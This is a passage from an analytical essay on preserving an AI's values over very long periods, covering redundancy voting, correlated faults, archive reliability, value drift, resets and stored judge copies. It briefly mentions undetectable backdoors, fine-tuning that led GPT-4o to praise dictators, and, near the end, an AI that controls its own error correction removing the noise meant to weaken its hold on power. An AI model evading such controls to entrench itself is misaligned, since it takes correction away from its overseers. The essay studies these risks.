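### Voting with unreliable parts

The table assumes that the vote never goes wrong. Over a million years, the operator has to decide the value of a bit about 1.4 × 10^23 times. If a single circuit counted the votes and rewrote all the copies, even an error rate of one in 10^23 decisions would probably leave a permanent error. Giving each copy its own voting circuit avoids this, because a mistake then damages only one copy and the next vote repairs it.

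Von Neumann worked out how unreliable such circuits can be. If three inputs are each wrong with probability η, independently of one another, and the voting circuit errs with probability ε, then its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

If 10% of the inputs are wrong and the circuit errs 1% of the time, one round of voting reduces the share of wrong bits to 3.7%, a second reduces it to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it close to 1%. If the circuit errs 20% of the time, the share instead rises from 10% to 22%, then 27%, and eventually approaches 50%. The threshold between these two outcomes is a circuit error rate of one in six. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends this result to votes among more than three inputs.

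A stored mind also has to run, and reliable computation is harder than reliable storage. Von Neumann's simplest method triples the number of parts for every step of a calculation, so 160 steps would require about 2 × 10^76 parts. A more practical version sends each signal along a bundle of wires and reads it as a 1 if at least 93% of them are active. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, the chance of a malfunction is 2.7% for bundles of 1,000 wires and 1.6 × 10^-10 for bundles of 10,000.

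Later designs need little extra hardware for longer times. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) describes one in which the number of copies grows as the square of log(*S* × *T*), where *S* is the computation's size and *T* is its length. For the model above, extending the time from a million years to a billion would take about 28% more copies. However, no finite memory of this type lasts forever, because a finite grid of simple machines that are all subject to noise eventually loses the information about its starting state, according to *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*.

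### When copies fail together

All these results come from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if the copies fail independently. A design flaw in a memory chip could affect every copy that uses the chip. A corrupted repair program could write the same wrong value to every copy, and the next vote would then fail to detect the error.

If a fault of this kind occurs once every 10,000 years on average, it will occur about 100 times in a million years, whether there are three copies or seven. Each occurrence could damage billions of bits. To keep the chance of one in that time below 1%, shared faults would have to occur less than once in 100 million years. By the 3/p rule used earlier for behavioural tests, confirming that rate would take about 300 million years of operation without a failure.

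Engineers of safety-critical software face a smaller version of this problem. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Observing one failure would take over a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 systems running in parallel. They also considered three programs that each fail once in a million runs, and that run every second and vote on the result. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a wrong result within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1%.

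Writing the programs separately does not make their failures independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification. Each program was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Interest in n-version programming has revived because AI has made programs cheap to write, according to The Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026). If the same AI model writes all the versions, they may share even more mistakes.

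Data archives have the same weakness. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues modelled data stored on two disks. On average, the data survived for 32 years without checks and 6,129 years with three checks a year. When one fault made a second ten times as likely, the latter figure fell to 613 years. Each extra copy would multiply the expected lifetime by about 4 million if faults were independent, but only by about ten in the most pessimistic case they considered. The fault rates are partly assumed, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact lifetimes.

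Finnveden and colleagues accept that copies don't fail independently when damage is large-scale, and rely on distance to protect them. Distance can protect copies from an earthquake, but not from a design flaw they all share. Baker and colleagues recommend using different hardware, software and administrators as well as different locations. The British Library, for example, designed its digital archive so that no single administrator could affect more than one copy. Such measures should make shared faults rarer, though nobody can show by testing that they are rare enough for the copies to last a million years.

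### Would anyone notice?

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that events large enough to defeat error correction are usually noticeable, because either the cause is visible, as when someone drops a computer, or the system malfunctions immediately. They think such events are much less likely to cause a hidden change that matters only in rare situations, especially if designers build the system to flag suspicious events.

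The evidence mostly suggests that large random damage to a neural network would be easy to notice, since huge weights and heavy noise usually produce gibberish. But faults shared by every copy can also be small and follow a pattern. A faulty repair program might shift every weight slightly, much as rounding does, and Kadadekar's audit included rounded models that still wrote well but refused far less. An institution that waited for an obvious malfunction could therefore miss a failure in every copy.

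Comparing hashes would be a much better way to detect damage, but it fails if the same fault also corrupts the stored hashes. A repair program might treat a damaged copy as the original, overwrite the others and calculate new hashes. Every check would then pass. The institution could reduce this risk by keeping the original hashes where the repair program can't change them.

Baker and colleagues list obsolete hardware and file formats among the main threats to archives, so the institution would have to move its data many times. If a new computer required rounding the weights, everyone would know about the conversion but might not notice that it had changed the model's values. The institution could avoid this by keeping the original bits and making new machines reproduce the old arithmetic exactly.

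### Preserving bits and preserving values

Perfect storage keeps the weights the same, but a system that acts in a changing world has to learn, and it may do so by legitimately updating its weights. Error-correcting memory protects the new weights as well as it protected the old ones, and comparing the weights with the originals flags every update, including the useful ones. The operator can't use either method to identify which updates changed the system's goals.

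Training can change a model's values without any hardware fault. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, for example, it began to praise dictators. An archive with seven copies would have preserved the altered model perfectly. The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect, since an ordinary fine-tuning run probably moves the weights much further than the two sign flips that destroyed one model's ability to do maths.

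An AI's goals can also shift when the concepts behind them change. Finnveden and colleagues note that an AI has to understand its goals in terms of other things it knows. For example, an AI told to preserve democracy relies on its concept of democracy. If experience changes that concept, the AI may act differently even though its instructions are the same.

Freezing a model's weights only partly protects its learned values, because the model can still learn by keeping notes and reading them later. What it reads can change its behaviour drastically, as the system prompt did in Arditi and colleagues' altered Llama-2-70B.

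### A separate file for values

Goals would be easier to preserve if an AI kept them in a separate file that learning could not change. In reply to a reader, Finnveden wrote that storing this file with enough redundancy and error correction would stabilize the goals and make the paper's discussion of drift mostly irrelevant. Finnveden had mainly imagined AI without this separation. Humans, the only existing example of general intelligence when the paper appeared, seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought.

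Current language models also don't cleanly separate safety from general ability, since some weights seem to matter for both. In the panda experiment, rounding could remove most of a hidden preference's effect while leaving the weight change that produced it almost intact. Saving that weight change in a file would therefore not have been enough to preserve the preference, which also depended on the rest of the network.

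A goal written in words or as a formula would be easier to copy than learned values. The AI would still need its other knowledge to interpret the goal, so its meaning could change even if the file were perfectly preserved. A reversed sign would also be more dangerous in an explicit goal, although keeping several copies protects against an isolated bit flip.

### Resets and stored judges

Finnveden and colleagues suggest limiting how long an AI can drift if it has no separate values file. An institution could reset the AI to a tested version after every short task, but this would erase whatever it had learned. For research and other long projects, which need more continuity, copies with less exposure to the work could supervise the AI doing it and approve each new idea or design.

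For difficult decisions, the institution could run a fresh copy of the stored original and ask for its judgement. This copy would not have drifted, but it would lack information about recent events, and its answer could depend on how it was briefed. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose briefing many copies differently and letting them discuss their conclusions. They would suspect drift if the answer depended on the order of the arguments, or if a less informed copy strongly objected to a fair summary of a more informed copy's position.

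A majority vote among the judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each independently wrong in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in about 0.9%. If they are copies with the same misconception, the majority is also wrong in 10%. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting removes effectively random drift, and they suggest giving the judges slightly different backgrounds. That may not be enough, because variants of one model can share weaknesses. Chang and colleagues found, for example, that different rounding methods tended to do the most damage on the same inputs. Judges with different training would probably be more independent, but they might also have different values.

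### Objections and replies

One objection is that new information should sometimes change how an AI applies its values. A system that wants to help patients should stop recommending a drug once it learns that the drug is harmful. Preventing all change would also prevent moral progress. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could block changes that most people would welcome. They reply that an institution could allow only the kinds of change it endorses, such as those made through democratic votes or moral reflection. They also argue that an institution that feared any drift could instead avoid troubling arguments, or even halt philosophical and technological progress, though they don't present this as desirable.

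Another objection is that a system might behave well in every test but badly when it sees an input the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system whenever it meets such an input and examining its internal calculations. How well this would work depends on progress in understanding neural networks. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some simple networks can contain undetectable backdoors, which is a reason for caution.

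The original may also have had the wrong values from the start, in which case perfect copies would preserve the mistake. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution could take its time over training and testing, and would need only human-level AI. But they concede that there may be no second chance if AI with bad goals takes control first.

They consider the storage argument solid and are less certain that drift can be prevented, though they think an institution could probably eliminate it in practice. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. Their confidence in storage is justified for independent hardware errors but seems too high for shared faults, which are too rare for anyone to measure in advance.

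Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, agrees that digital values could last but considers this dangerous, because error correction would also stabilize a dictatorship run by AI. It proposes adding random noise to the AI's weights to weaken its control, though it acknowledges that this would probably make the AI less capable in general. The experiments on weight noise suggest that this method would be crude, since a little noise changes almost nothing and a lot destroys abilities along with values. An AI that controlled its own error correction could also remove the noise.

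Its other main proposal, restarting the AI regularly, closely resembles the resets that Finnveden and colleagues recommend for keeping values stable. A restart could weaken an AI's hold on power if people could intervene before it relearned how the world had changed. But if loyal copies stayed in control in the meantime, the restart would only restore the original values.
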